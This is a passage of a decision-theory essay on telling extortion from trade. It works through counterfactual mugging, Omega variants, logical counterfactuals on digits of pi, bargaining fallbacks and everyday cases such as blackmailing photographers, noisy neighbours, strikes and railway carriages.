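Some philosophers call such a mixture a "throffer", a proposal that leaves you better off than normal if you comply and worse off than normal if you don't. The analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts throffers as threats because it is based on what happens to someone who refuses, whereas the never-modelled criterion depends on what happens to someone who pays, so it can fail to class them as extortion. If the default is no contact, Armstrong's conditions give a mixed result, because the carried-out threat is worse for the agent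 than the default but surrendering is better.

Much depends on why the party gave the $500. If it gives $500 to everyone, the agent would have had the money without being modelled, so a payer is $100 worse off. But the party may give only to agents it expects to pay. This could make sense if the gift is, say, information that is worth $500 to the agent and costs almost nothing to pass on. An agent the party had never modelled would then have received nothing, so a payer is $400 better off. This arrangement resembles a sale on credit with a severe penalty for not paying.

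The agent could compare each demand separately with never having received it. This exposes a threat added to an unconditional gift, but it would also rule out buying on credit. When the bill arrives, the buyer already has the goods, so the bill by itself is just a demand for money with a penalty attached. A lender who foresaw that the buyer would refuse to pay would not lend. Omega's request for $100 also looks like a pure loss when considered alone.

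Judging each party's dealings as a whole allows for credit, but it can also let a good bargain hide a threat, as with the seller and the tyres. After the $500 gift, the party could make four demands for $100 and still leave the agent $100 ahead. The result also depends on who counts as one party. A racketeer could buy the firm that gave the $500, and the gift would then offset the racketeer's demands. Conversely, if a shop had a separate company send its bills, that company would seem to be extorting the shop's customers. Adding up the agent's dealings with everyone is even worse. An agent that had gained $10,000 from trade could pay a hundred extortioners $100 each and still be no worse off than if nobody had ever modelled it.

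It seems better to group together the things the other party would not have done if it had been sure the agent would refuse its demand. If it would then have neither given the gift nor made the demand, the two belong together and an agent that pays has made a trade. If it would have given the gift anyway, the agent should judge the demand separately. Goods bought on credit therefore belong with the bill, but a threat to slash a customer's tyres does not belong with the sale. However, the agent needs to know what the other party would have done if it had expected a refusal, and a threatener has an obvious reason to claim that it would not have given the gift without making the threat.

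Taxes are hard to classify as extortion or trade even when everyone knows the facts. A town can't easily withhold clean air or safe streets from one resident who is sure never to pay. That resident would get most of the benefits anyway, so the tax bill, backed by the threat of prison, is a demand that offers little in return. But if the town expected every resident to refuse, it couldn't provide the services at all. The verdict therefore depends on whether residents ask what would happen if only one of them refused to pay, or if everyone who reasons as they do refused.

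## Does it matter whether chance or the other party created the losing branch?

An agent often cannot tell what the other party would have done without the prospect of payment, but it may be easier to see how the agent came to be in the losing branch. In counterfactual mugging, a coin put the agent there, and the coin would have landed the same way whatever the agent's policy. In acausal extortion, the agent faces a demand because the threatener expects it to pay. One possible test is therefore whether the agent's willingness to pay makes the losing branch more likely. The agent should refuse if it does; otherwise the branch is a matter of chance, and the agent can pay when paying is the better policy.

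This test gives the usual answers in the running cases. As Nesov's contrast between payoffs and probabilities suggested, the agent's policy changes its chance of facing a threatener's demand but not the chance that the coin lands tails. In the trade, the agent's policy doesn't affect which side it is on. Alice's card game from Demski and Garrabrant also passes, because her policy affects what Bob infers from a hidden card but not which card she draws.

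An older version of the mugging makes the role of chance especially clear. In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described a puzzle by Josh von Korff, then a physics student at Berkeley, and a comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* quotes his description. A traveller in Ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. As in the mugging, the god's gift depends on whether the traveller would have given something to a beggar. The traveller's generosity has no effect on which of the two he meets.

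### Rain, fire and photographers

The comparison between paying a threatener and carrying an umbrella, from the discussion of Christiano's test, also illustrates the new test. People make threats because they expect you to change your behaviour, whereas rain falls regardless of how you would respond.

Suppose it rains on three days in ten, a soaking costs you $20, and carrying an umbrella costs you $2 a day in inconvenience. Going without costs $6 a day on average, so you should carry the umbrella. But if rain fell only on people who habitually carried umbrellas, you would do better not to carry one. If you had always carried an umbrella, leaving it at home once would not tell you which case you were in, because the rain would still depend on your old habit.

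Harm from another person can sometimes be treated like harm from chance. A commenter on Armstrong's post about extortion and trade wanted the option of paying an assailant to hit less hard, if the assailant was going to hit anyway. By the test, this payment is acceptable as long as it doesn't attract more assailants.

The agent has to apply the test to the probability of the danger that the money protects against, not the probability of being asked for money. In the earlier example, the homeowner has a 1 in 500 chance of a fire whether or not they would buy insurance. (Insured owners may be more careless, but the insurer loses money if they are.) However, insurers try to sell policies to people who are likely to buy them, so the probability of being asked for money rises with willingness to pay. If the "losing branch" were the one in which someone asks for money, insurance would fail the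 test along with the protection racket. Using the probability of the danger distinguishes the two, because shopkeepers' willingness to pay leads racketeers to burn shops, while insurers don't start fires.

The commenter who contrasted the two businesses concluded that tolerating extortion keeps people in business who make the world worse. Another commenter thought this was backwards. In their view, the main problem is that people are able and willing to do harm, and charging money to refrain is secondary. The first commenter seems right about racketeers who want only money and would have no reason to burn anything if nobody paid. The second view fits arsonists who enjoy setting fires.

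Armstrong's photographer passes the test if the adulterous couple wandered into his picture by accident, and fails it if he was waiting for couples who would pay. He also fails if he works in that spot only because photographers who work elsewhere go out of business. Couples are then more likely to be photographed because couples pay, even though nobody intended this.

Whether extortion is profitable can depend on how many of its targets would pay. Suppose a photographer who works near a popular meeting place could earn $200 a week doing other work. He catches two couples a week and charges each $150 for his silence. If every couple pays, he makes $300 and has reason to stay. If more than a third refuse, he makes less than $200 on average and would earn more elsewhere. One couple's refusal has almost no effect on whether he stays, because he can't tell in advance who will pay. A couple whose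 decision has no connection with anyone else's can treat the photograph as bad luck and pay if his silence is worth $150 to them. Couples who all reason in the same way should also consider that a policy of refusing would drive the photographers away.

### A fair coin in a harmful game

Even when chance creates the losing branch, the agent may prefer not to play the game at all. In a constructed example, another party tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it does $10,000 of harm to the agent unless it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails.

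An agent that pays loses $50 on average, and one that refuses loses $5,000, so paying is better by $4,950, as in the mugging. The game is the mugging with $10,000 subtracted from every heads outcome, which affects payers and refusers equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged. But a payer in the mugging is on average $4,950 better off than someone who never plays, while a payer in the harmful game is $50 worse off.

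The coin flip determines which branch of the game the agent is in, but the other party chooses whether to play the game at all. If the party plays with everyone, the agent should pay, even if it resents the game. If the party plays only with agents it expects to pay, because it wants their $50 on average, the agent should refuse, since an agent that refuses never has to play and loses nothing.

In intermediate cases, the better policy depends on how much more often the other party makes payers play than refusers. Let *g* be the probability that a payer has to play, and *h* the probability that a refuser does. Paying then costs $50*g* on average, and refusing costs $5,000*h*. Refusing is better if *h* is less than *g*/100, so refusers must play less than one hundredth as often as payers. The mugging has no such threshold, because payers gain $4,950 per game on average and refusers gain nothing,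 however often each plays.

An extortioner could add a coin toss to any demand to make it look like counterfactual mugging. The target would be right to believe that the coin was fair and that its policy had no effect on how the coin landed. But it would still need to know why the extortioner had tossed a coin for it.

### One dollar or a million

*The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, a puzzle on LessWrong, similarly combines a fair coin with a threat. Omega flips the coin and predicts what you would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way. It seals the prediction in an envelope, tells you the real result, explains the rules and asks you for $1. After you decide, Omega opens the envelope. If the prediction is that you would have refused, Omega does $1 million of damage to you.

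| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay either way | −$1 | −$1 |
| Refuse either way | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Pay only on heads | −$1,000,001 | $0 |
| Pay only on tails | $0 | −$1,000,001 |

Paying on one side of the coin protects you only if it lands on the other. Someone who ignores the branch that didn't happen will therefore refuse to pay and lose a million dollars whichever way the coin lands. The puzzle is an argument against the view that you should stop caring about possible worlds once you have observed that you are not in them. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote "Embedded Agency", thinks that every argument he knows for maximizing expected utility assumes or implies this view.

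One reader said he would keep his dollar. He argued that the other version of himself did not exist, so nobody could punish either of them. Others replied that he had just announced what he would do if the coin landed the other way, so Omega would predict this correctly and punish the person who did exist.

Chris Leong and another LessWrong user, Cousin_it, independently invented an earlier version of the puzzle that includes a reward. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would also have paid on the other result. Payers end up $9,900 ahead either way, so they are glad that Omega appeared, while refusers get nothing. The refined version has the same kind of coin and the same losing policy, but its payers would prefer that Omega had never appeared.

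A commenter objected that changing the rewards to damage turns a bribe into extortion. According to the commenter, Yudkowsky thinks you should pay up when bribed but not when extorted, because paying up makes people more likely to treat you the same way. The puzzle's author called this a good point and asked readers to assume that nobody would ever find out, that nothing could discourage Omega, and that Omega would never do anything like this again.

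With these assumptions, paying is clearly the better policy, but that conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that nothing could discourage Omega. Secrecy and a promise never to return would not guarantee this, because a perfect predictor could work out before tossing the coin whether you would pay, and leave you alone if you would not. Refusing would then be better, provided that refusers face the game less than one millionth as often as payers.

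It is also unclear how much the coin matters. Another reader thought the refined puzzle was the same as a demand for $1 backed by a threat of $1 million in damage. That is right for anyone who would give the same answer on heads and tails, since their payment and the prediction that spares them always go together. A critic of the earlier version argued that paying there resembles taking only the closed box in Newcomb's Problem. You pay to benefit yourself in the branch you are in, and you don't have to care about any other. The ordinary mugging offers no such benefit, so someone could consistently pay in both symmetric puzzles and still refuse Nesov's Omega. One suggested fix is to ask for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, so that you can't assume your two answers will match.

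### Offers made only to payers

The test also fails in the other direction, because a losing branch that exists only for payers can be part of a good arrangement. Suppose that before tossing the coin, Omega predicts whether each agent would pay, and offers Nesov's game only to those that would. Willingness to pay then raises the probability of the losing branch from zero to one half. Extortion also makes the losing branch more likely for payers, but in this game payers gain $4,950 on average and refusers only miss the opportunity.

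| Constructed game | Payer's chance of a demand | Refuser's chance of a demand | Payer's average result | Refuser's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging, open to everyone | ½ | ½ | $4,950 | $0 |
| Mugging, payers only | ½ | 0 | $4,950 | $0 |
| Harmful coin, played with everyone | ½ | ½ | −$50 | −$5,000 |
| Harmful coin, payers only | ½ | 0 | −$50 | $0 |

The test implies that the agent should pay in both games that include everyone and refuse in both games that include only payers. Refusing is wrong in the mugging that Omega offers only to payers. The test gives the right policy for the harmful coin, but it doesn't show that the version played with everyone is harmful.

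The Greek traveller can run into the same problem. Suppose a beggar costs the traveller $100 and a god gives $10,000. If beggars find out which travellers are generous and wait beside their road, a traveller meets more beggars by being generous. Generosity is still worthwhile as long as there are fewer than a hundred beggars for every god. Ordinary trade is similar, since shops open where people are willing to buy.

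*Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that when players may face further threats, the signals they send by their responses can work in both directions. As with bribes and extortion, attracting more of what you pay for is bad only if you want less of it. So the agent still needs Christiano's test, or some baseline, to decide whether it wants the arrangement. Asking whether chance created the losing branch instead helps the agent identify which probabilities it can treat as fixed when it compares policies, and which its policy would change.

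### Coins chosen because they lost

A fair coin can also mislead the agent if the other party already knows how it landed. In the comments under *Counterfactual Mugging*, one participant explained that Omega may know the result in advance, as long as the odds were even from the agent's point of view. For example, Omega might say that it will toss the coin in a thousand years and has foreseen tails. Another participant added that Omega's decision to offer the bet must not depend on what it knows about the coin.

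Without this condition, payers can lose every time. A swindler could toss a thousand fair coins, pick one that landed tails, and ask for $100. It could also promise $10,000 to any payer whose coin landed heads and never have to pay, because it would only start games with coins that landed tails. Everything it told the agent about the coin would be true. Nesov's Omega also truthfully says that it would have paid this agent if this coin had landed heads, which a swindler can't truthfully say if it would have kept quiet on heads.

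An agent that is unsure can allow for a swindle. Let *r* be the probability, judged before the agent hears the result, that the party plays only with coins it knows landed tails, and assume the game is otherwise fair. The chance of playing and getting heads is then (1 − *r*)/2. With Nesov's amounts, paying is the better policy if this chance is above 1 in 101, so *r* can be as high as 98 percent. If the prize were only $200, the chance would have to be above one third, and the agent should refuse once *r* reached one third.

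A large prize can therefore outweigh a lot of suspicion, but it is also a reason to be suspicious, because a fair game costs Omega an average of $4,950 per payer. A participant in the same thread wondered why Omega would bet at all when it can already predict everything, and answered that Omega does not seem to mind giving money away, since it leaves people boxes containing a million dollars in Newcomb's Problem. An agent that met an unknown predictor interested in making money would have good reason to put *r* close to 1.

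The agent may also have to consider predictors other than the one it has met. Commenters imagined a being called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose a box holds No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, and the agent must choose its policy before opening the box. Paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − *p*), and refusing is worth $10,000*p*, so paying is better if *p* is below about 33 percent.

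One reply was that No-mega hardly matters once Omega has appeared, because the problem stipulates that Omega exists, while No-mega remains almost impossible. But this seems to use Omega's appearance as evidence, which an updateless agent is not supposed to do. Another commenter answered that the agent is choosing what to do when it sees Omega, and that an unseen No-mega is watching in only a small fraction of those cases. That is plausible if predictors who reward refusal are rare. The box could contain either Omega or No-mega, which doesn't affect whether Omega's coin is fair but can still make refusal the better policy.

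### Digits of pi

Logical counterfactual mugging replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. Omega says it has calculated the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8. Because 8 is even, Omega asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would have paid on an even digit. Most people don't know the digit, so to them it seems as random as a coin flip.

Unlike a coin flip, a digit of pi could not have turned out differently, which makes it harder to say what Omega predicts. Suppose the game is about the 10,001st digit, which is 5. Because the digit is odd, Omega has to decide whether to give out the prize, and for that it needs to know what the agent would do if the digit were even. One proposal is that Omega finds the step in the agent's program that checks whether the digit is odd, replaces the result with "even", and runs the rest. If the altered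 program does not pay, the agent gets no prize.

This is simple enough when a program has a single line for the digit. A critic asked about a case where Omega's question is whether 0 is odd, or whether 1 is even. The critic argued that there is no objective answer to what you would do if 1 were even, so Omega's prediction would depend on arbitrary details of how Omega works. The reply was that the same idea applies, although a fact used throughout an agent's reasoning is much harder to alter than one that appears in a single place.

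Omega's method also determines whether the agent should calculate the digit for itself. The policy "pay unless I work out that the digit is even" does well in both cases if Omega predicts what the agent will do after its calculation. When the digit is even, the agent keeps its $100. When it is odd, Omega predicts that the agent will work this out and be willing to pay, so it gives the agent the prize. But if Omega changes the result of the calculation to "even", it finds that the agent would refuse, and the agent gets nothing when the digit is odd.

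Even with a satisfactory method of prediction, the agent needs to know why Omega asked about this digit. A commenter pointed out that Omega could reliably take people's money by looking up the digit beforehand. The reply was that Omega isn't trying to win, and that its decision to play doesn't depend on the details of the game. Treating the digit's position as random makes this precise. If Omega picks a position at random from a long stretch of pi, the agent wins about half of the possible games, and picking the 10,000th digit instead of the 10,001st is like a coin landing tails. But if Omega picks the 10,000th digit because that digit is even, it is swindling the agent.

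*the many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* works through an example where the odds are harder to determine. Omega's program calculates the first digit of a tower of five 2s, which equals 2 to the power of 65,536 and starts with a 2. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $10. If it is odd, Omega pays $9 to agents that it predicts would have paid on an even digit. The agent can read this program but can't use it to be sure what would happen if the digit were odd, because Omega might not exist in that case. If there would have been no game, the agent probably shouldn't pay.

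If the game would have taken place, the agent must still decide how much weight to give the odd case. The post uses Benford's law, which describes how often each first digit occurs in many collections of numbers. Smaller digits are more common, and the chance of an even first digit is 39.11 percent. Paying is then worth 0.6089 × $9 − 0.3911 × $10, or about $1.57 on average. If odd and even digits were equally likely, paying would lose 50 cents on average. Whether the agent should pay therefore depends on what it thinks the number is a typical example of.

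A commenter on the post suggested asking why Omega used this number and what else it might have used. If Omega always uses towers of exponents, Benford's law gives the odds of an even first digit. For a digit of pi, even and odd are about equally likely. Paying is the better policy when the chance of an even digit is below 9 in 19, or about 47 percent. If Omega uses either a tower or a digit of pi, the agent should pay when the probability of a tower is above about 24 percent. But if Omega either uses a typical tower or searches for a number with an even first digit, refusing is better once the probability of a search reaches about 14 percent. Another commenter avoided the problem by stipulating that the agent cares equally about the two cases. The post's author accepted this as part of a problem description, but did not see where equal weights would come from otherwise.

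The agent also has to decide how long to keep using its original odds. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that an AI that bets on digits of pi, and doesn't want to rewrite its own rules later, seems to need a fixed set of odds for mathematical facts. It would then keep paying even once the fact is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. The post looks for a way to avoid this conclusion. One commenter doubts that the mugging is well defined when a mathematical fact replaces the coin.

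An agent's builder can also set its original odds. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* points out that an agent built for a world where the coin landed tails, and which gives heads no weight in its beliefs or values, has no reason to give up $100. Another forum writer asked who would build such an agent. Only builders who already knew that the coin had landed tails and were not inclined to pay themselves would have a motive.

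## Does the arrangement create value or only threaten to destroy it?

Another approach is to add up what both parties end up with, since an agent can know that a coin was fair without knowing whether the game around it is worth having. Trade should leave the parties with more in total than if they had never dealt with each other. Extortion moves wealth from one party to the other and relies on a threat to destroy some of it.

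*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, and pressing it would cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dealings | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 | $20,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 | $9,500 |

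Bob's payment creates no value, and his refusal can cut the total by more than half. In the acausal trade, the total rises from zero to four units if both parties give, and each ends up with two.

The total stays at $20,000 only if threats always work. If one Bob in ten refused and Alice always pressed the button, the average pair would lose $1,050. Someone equally likely to be Alice or Bob would then lose $525 on average, whereas they would break even if every Bob paid. People also spend money on making and resisting threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a likely target has reason to prepare long before anyone threatens it, perhaps by acquiring counterthreats or holding its wealth in forms that are useless to a threatener, such as knowledge. A commenter under *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* concluded that a group whose members blackmail each other tends to become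 poorer over time than one that deters blackmail.

### When the total misleads

An arrangement can raise total value without being a trade. Suppose a distant threatener demands one unit from its target, and that unit is worth three to the threatener, as in the running trade. If the target pays, the total rises by two units, but the target is one unit worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other. So the test has to require that both parties gain, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* does in its definition of trade. But then measuring the total adds little, because the target's own loss shows that the arrangement is extortion.

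Calculating a total also requires a common unit. Alice and Bob can both count in dollars, but distant parties who care about different things have no shared unit, and anyone can make one party's gains look larger by measuring them in a smaller unit. Requiring both parties to gain avoids this problem as well.

Neither version of the test works for counterfactual mugging. On tails, a paying agent gives Omega $100, and on heads, Omega gives that agent $10,000. The total is the same whatever the agent's policy, so it gives the agent no reason to pay. If both parties have to gain, the mugging fails the test, because Omega loses an average of $4,950 each time it plays with an agent who pays. Omega may not care about money, in which case the agent gains and nobody is worse off, but the argument for paying is the same whether Omega cares or not.

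A similar idea in philosophy has the same difficulty. *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness* (Wysocki, 2024) discusses Nozick's view that an exchange's being unproductive is reason enough to prohibit it. Roughly, an unproductive payment only transfers money, which is true of both the $100 handed over on tails and Bob's $1,000. Insurance also only transfers money, but it creates value because a homeowner needs a dollar more after a fire than before one. Nesov's calculation doesn't depend on any such difference in need.

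### Where to start counting

Whether a payment creates value can depend on when one starts counting gains and losses. Walter Block, a libertarian economist, argues in a *Vermont Law Review* article that blackmail is like any other mutually beneficial transaction. In his example, a blackmailer asks an unfaithful husband for $1,000 not to tell his wife. Silence is worth $5,000 to the husband, so he gains $4,000 by paying. The blackmailer gains about $1,000, since sending the wife a letter and photographs would have taken only postage and a moment's time.

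These figures count from when the blackmailer already has the photographs and is ready to send them. If we count from before he took them, the husband loses $1,000, and the blackmailer gains $1,000 minus what he spent getting them. Maggiolino, Montani and Tuzet (2014), in *The Market for Gossip*, describe blackmail as digging up dirt that would otherwise have stayed buried, then reburying it for money. They note that an economist would call this unproductive.

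Even in honest trade, whether both sides gain depends on the starting point. A LessWrong commenter imagined a baker who has spent $1 on ingredients and will throw the bread away if nobody buys it. Once the bread exists, selling it for one cent leaves both sides better off. Compared with before he baked it, though, the baker has lost 99 cents.

A threat looks most productive when gains are measured from the threatened outcome. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor discusses the CoCo ("cooperative-competitive") value, a rule for dividing gains. Each side chooses a fallback to carry out if negotiations fail. The two sides then do whatever maximizes their total and split the gain over the fallback equally. In Diffractor's example, someone who can do $1,000 of harm at no cost gets $500 for not doing it.

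Under this rule, Alice's best fallback is to press the button. That would leave her and Bob with a total of $9,500, so they gain $10,500 if she doesn't press it. Splitting that gain equally leaves Alice with $14,750 and Bob with $5,250. The rule awards her $4,750 of Bob's money, although she asked for only $1,000. It also gives everyone a reason to invent worse threats, even if nobody ever carries them out.

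### The threatener's best alternative

In a LessWrong discussion of acausal threats, the user wedrifid proposed looking at the best the other party could do for itself without a deal, which negotiators call its "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". By wedrifid's test, a party is threatening you if it does something worse for itself than that alternative in order to influence you. If Bob refuses, Alice can keep her $10,000. Pressing the button would leave her with $9,500, so she is making a threat.

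This resembles Armstrong's third condition for extortion, that carrying out the threat must be worse for the extorter than backing down, and is enough by itself to classify the running cases. When an agent won't pay, the distant trader keeps its unit and Omega keeps its $10,000, which is the best either can do for itself, but the threatener spends $50 on doing harm. The agent can reach this result without judging the mugging from before the coin toss. But it still has to be updateless to want to hand over $100 on tails, because knowing that Omega isn't making a threat doesn't give it a reason to pay.

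A commenter under *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* expressed a similar idea as a set of preferences. Suppose Alice chooses between A and B, and Bob chooses between C and D. She will do B if he does D, and A if he does C. In both an offer and blackmail:

- Alice prefers D to C;
- Bob prefers B to A, and C to D;
- both prefer B and D together to A and C together.

Alice promises to do B if Bob does what she wants, and A otherwise. Whether this is an offer or blackmail depends only on which she would prefer if Bob's action made no difference to her. If she would prefer A, it is an offer, because she wants something in return for doing B, just as a baker would rather keep his bread than give it away. If she would prefer B, it is blackmail, because she would rather do what she is promising anyway. Counterfactual mugging fits neither pattern, since Omega loses by playing.

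This assumes that Alice's preference between A and B doesn't depend on what Bob does, which another participant questioned. Someone else pointed out that punishing a criminal would count as blackmail, since a state would usually rather not pay for a prison cell and threatens to do so only to influence people. One suggestion was to call everything that fits the pattern a threat and reserve "blackmail" for threats that social conventions don't legitimize. Like the appeal to rights, this distinction helps little with distant strangers.

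Diffractor uses a similar idea to repair the CoCo rule. Each side's fallback has to be its best response if negotiations break down, not an action chosen because it is bad for the other side. Alice would not press the button if she had given up on being paid. The fallback is therefore $10,000 each, there is no gain to split, and Bob owes her nothing.

However, more than one pair of fallbacks may qualify. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Each driver's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does, so the rule doesn't determine which of them swerves. Diffractor presents the repair as a possible way forward, not a solution.

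One commenter suggested basing the fallback on what happens when bargaining fails, but acknowledged that nobody observes the conflicts that agreements prevent. The same commenter was uneasy about dismissing extreme threats as not credible, because an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance may do best by committing to a harsh fallback. In the discussion with wedrifid, another participant objected that a blackmailer might change its best alternative. The test would also miss a threatener whose best alternative is to carry out the harm.

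### The noisy neighbour

In a 2011 LessWrong discussion, a commenter imagined asking a neighbour to turn down his music. In one version, the neighbour apologizes, says he loves it loud, and offers to turn it down for $10. In the other, he admits he plays it loudly so that people will pay him to stop, and asks for the same $10. The commenter called the first a trade and the second extortion, although the choice in both is between paying $10 and putting up with the noise.

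Suppose the noise costs you $30. The music lover gets $5 worth of pleasure from it, and the profiteer would pay $5 to avoid hearing it.

| Outcome | You, with the music lover | Music lover | You, with the profiteer | Profiteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You pay for quiet | −$10 | $10 | −$10 | $10 |
| You refuse and the noise continues | −$30 | $5 | −$30 | −$5 |
| He never expected you to pay | −$30 | $5 | $0 | $0 |

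Another participant remarked that "You can't read a payoff table and declare it extortion or trade." That is right if the table contains only your own payoffs from paying and refusing, which are identical for the two neighbours. But adding either the neighbour's payoffs or the bottom row would be enough to tell extortion from trade. The neighbour's payoffs show that only the profiteer makes himself worse off by carrying on. The bottom row shows that paying the music lover raises the total by $25 compared with no dealings, while paying the profiteer doesn't raise it.

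### Spending money to improve one's position

The profiteer puts up with music he dislikes to get a better bargaining position. A commenter on Armstrong's post about extortion and trade thought extortion was best defined as spending resources to improve one's bargaining position in a zero-sum way. Nesov had tentatively made a similar suggestion in *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, that the default might be the outcome in which agents spend fewer resources on actions that are only a means to something else.

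This definition covers some cases that are awkward for the best-alternative test. Block's blackmailer would hardly be worse off for posting the photographs, so that test gives only weak evidence of extortion. But if he spent a week following the husband, he did so only to have something to sell back to him. A photographer who caught the couple by accident did nothing to improve his position.

But honest traders also spend resources on bargaining. A buyer might spend an afternoon getting a quote from a second supplier only to make the first one lower its price. This effort creates no value, since the seller loses whatever the buyer saves. Distant trading partners likewise have to spend resources modelling each other before they can bargain.

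In another LessWrong thread, someone brought up companies that spend millions analysing a market before they set their prices. The reply was that these companies usually can't use their analysis to make refusing worse for the customer. A buyer who walks away from a market stall hoping for a lower price doesn't make refusing any worse for the seller, but one who threatens to break the seller's legs does.

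This is a better place to draw the line, but making people worse off for refusing can be innocent too. The same commenter gave the example of the fax machine, which reduced the demand for messengers and so made it more expensive to run an office without a fax. The manufacturer profits from this, but the machine is also useful, whereas the profiteer's noise has no use except to make people worse off if they refuse to pay.

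### Resignations, strikes and boycotts

Walking away from a good deal also destroys value, in a sense. The item is worth $100 to the buyer, and the seller would accept anything above $50. If the seller insists on $95 and the buyer leaves, they lose a gain of almost $50 that they could have shared. But they are no worse off than if they had never dealt with each other, whereas Alice's button leaves the total far below what it would have been without any dealings. Wedrifid treated how to divide the gains from trade as a separate, harder problem, in which negotiation and extortion really are equivalent.

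A comment under *Extortion beats brinksmanship but the audience matters* shows how refusing a deal can come close to extortion. A large retailer pays $1 to investigate each supplier, and none will sell for less than $10. One offers to sell for $10.50. The retailer refuses and publicizes the refusal, although buying from another supplier would cost at least $11, including the investigation. It gives up at least 50 cents to build a reputation that will frighten other suppliers into lowering their prices.

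The difference between leaving and doing harm shrinks further when one side depends on the deal. According to Ginsburg and Shechtman's *Blackmail*, legal writers have struggled to define blackmail in a way that separates it from lawful threats in bargaining. A key employee may lawfully threaten to quit unless given a raise, even when the employer is especially vulnerable.

Suppose an employer has spent $40,000 on a project that will bring in $100,000 if one employee finishes it for the agreed pay of $30,000. The employee now demands $80,000. The employer loses $40,000 if it refuses and the employee leaves, and $20,000 if it gives in. Either way, it would have been better off never starting, even though the finished project creates value. If another firm is offering the employee $35,000, leaving is better for the employee than working for the agreed pay, so it isn't a threat under the best-alternative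 test. If the best other job pays $20,000, leaving costs the employee $10,000 compared with the agreed pay. Leaving then counts as a threat if the employee can still finish the project for that pay, but not if the employer's refusal has ended the original agreement.

Pay disputes raise the same problem. *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives an example in which profits are falling and management wants to cut pay. The union takes the company's long-standing policy of decent pay as the default, while management takes a profitable company as the default. If the two sides reach a rough understanding, it isn't clear whether that becomes the default for the rest of the talks.

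When firefighters strike, the union and city hall may each accuse the other of endangering people. A commenter under *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* compared this to the game of chicken. Each side does well by standing firm if the other gives way. If neither gives way, both do badly, and each is blackmailing the other. Adding up the losses shows that the dispute is wasteful, but not which side should concede.

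Armstrong thinks that many of the civil rights movement's boycotts would count as extortion under some choices of default, and that extortion can be a way to obtain fair treatment. Boycotters give up buying something they want, and cost a business money, to change what it does. If the default is that the business carries on as before, they are threatening to destroy value. If the default is equal treatment, the business was already doing harm, and the boycott looks more like what *Factors of extortion scenarios* calls retaliation, an act that hurts both sides but responds to the other's harmful or uncooperative behaviour.

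The same post suggests that people find retaliation more acceptable because it can sustain cooperation, so the average person benefits from its existence. It considers judging a practice by comparing worlds with and without it. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency technically extorts help from someone who cares only about themselves, but most people are better off with such a law. Similarly, people might benefit from a right to strike even if some strikes destroy more than they achieve. This comparison helps in deciding which practices to support, but an employer facing a strike still has to decide whether this union would have struck against an employer known never to concede.

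### Uncomfortable carriages and other mixtures

Railway companies once made third-class carriages deliberately uncomfortable, which shows how a threat can be part of a useful service. The nineteenth-century French economist Jules Dupuit, quoted in a *NZ Herald* column, observed that the companies did not leave the carriages roofless just to save a few thousand francs. An editorial from the period, available on the Victorian Web, objected to making twenty passengers suffer in the hope of driving two of them into a more expensive carriage.

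Suppose, using the editorial's proportions, that two passengers each pay two shillings extra and the other eighteen each suffer discomfort worth one shilling. The company collects four shillings by imposing eighteen shillings' worth of discomfort. The railway may still create much more value than that. Some lines might have needed the extra fares to keep running, in which case the bad seats helped to pay for everyone's journey. The commenter who brought up the carriages also mentioned software with built-in restrictions that disappear when you buy the professional version. The commenter thought people may dislike this because they believe that anyone who can make you better off with no effort ought to do it.

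Other software becomes more useful as more people join and deliberately locks its users in. A LessWrong commenter regarded such products as a blend of trade and extortion. Another commenter distinguished the cost of never buying a product from the cost of switching away from it later. Governments can exploit a similar dependence. In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) study how great powers such as the United States and China use existing trade and financial links to exert power over other countries. Threats to cut these links work because the links are valuable to both sides.

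For mixtures like these, asking how much of a demand is extortion may be more useful than asking whether it is extortion at all. *Factors of extortion scenarios* provides three ratios, but they measure how well a threat is likely to work. The first compares Alice's possible gain of $1,000 with her possible loss of $500, a ratio of 2. The second compares what Bob could gain by not giving in, $1,000, with what he could lose, $9,000, a ratio of one ninth. The third compares the harm to Bob with the cost to Alice, a ratio of 20. Extortion is more feasible when the first and third ratios are high and the second is low.

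Now suppose Bob also has a button, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he will certainly press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would then cost Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000. The first ratio falls to 0.4 and the third to 4.4, so the threat is much less attractive to her. But all of the $1,000 she demands is still extortion.

You can grade a demand more directly by asking how much of the price depends on harm that someone created in order to charge for stopping it. Suppose the music lover would normally play at a volume that costs you $20, but turns it up until it costs you $30 and asks for $25 to stop altogether. His pleasure is still worth $5. Compared with his usual volume, stopping the music raises total value by $15, but paying $25 leaves you $5 worse off. You could treat him as a trader up to $20 and refuse to pay any more. If he expected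 this, he would gain nothing by turning the music up.

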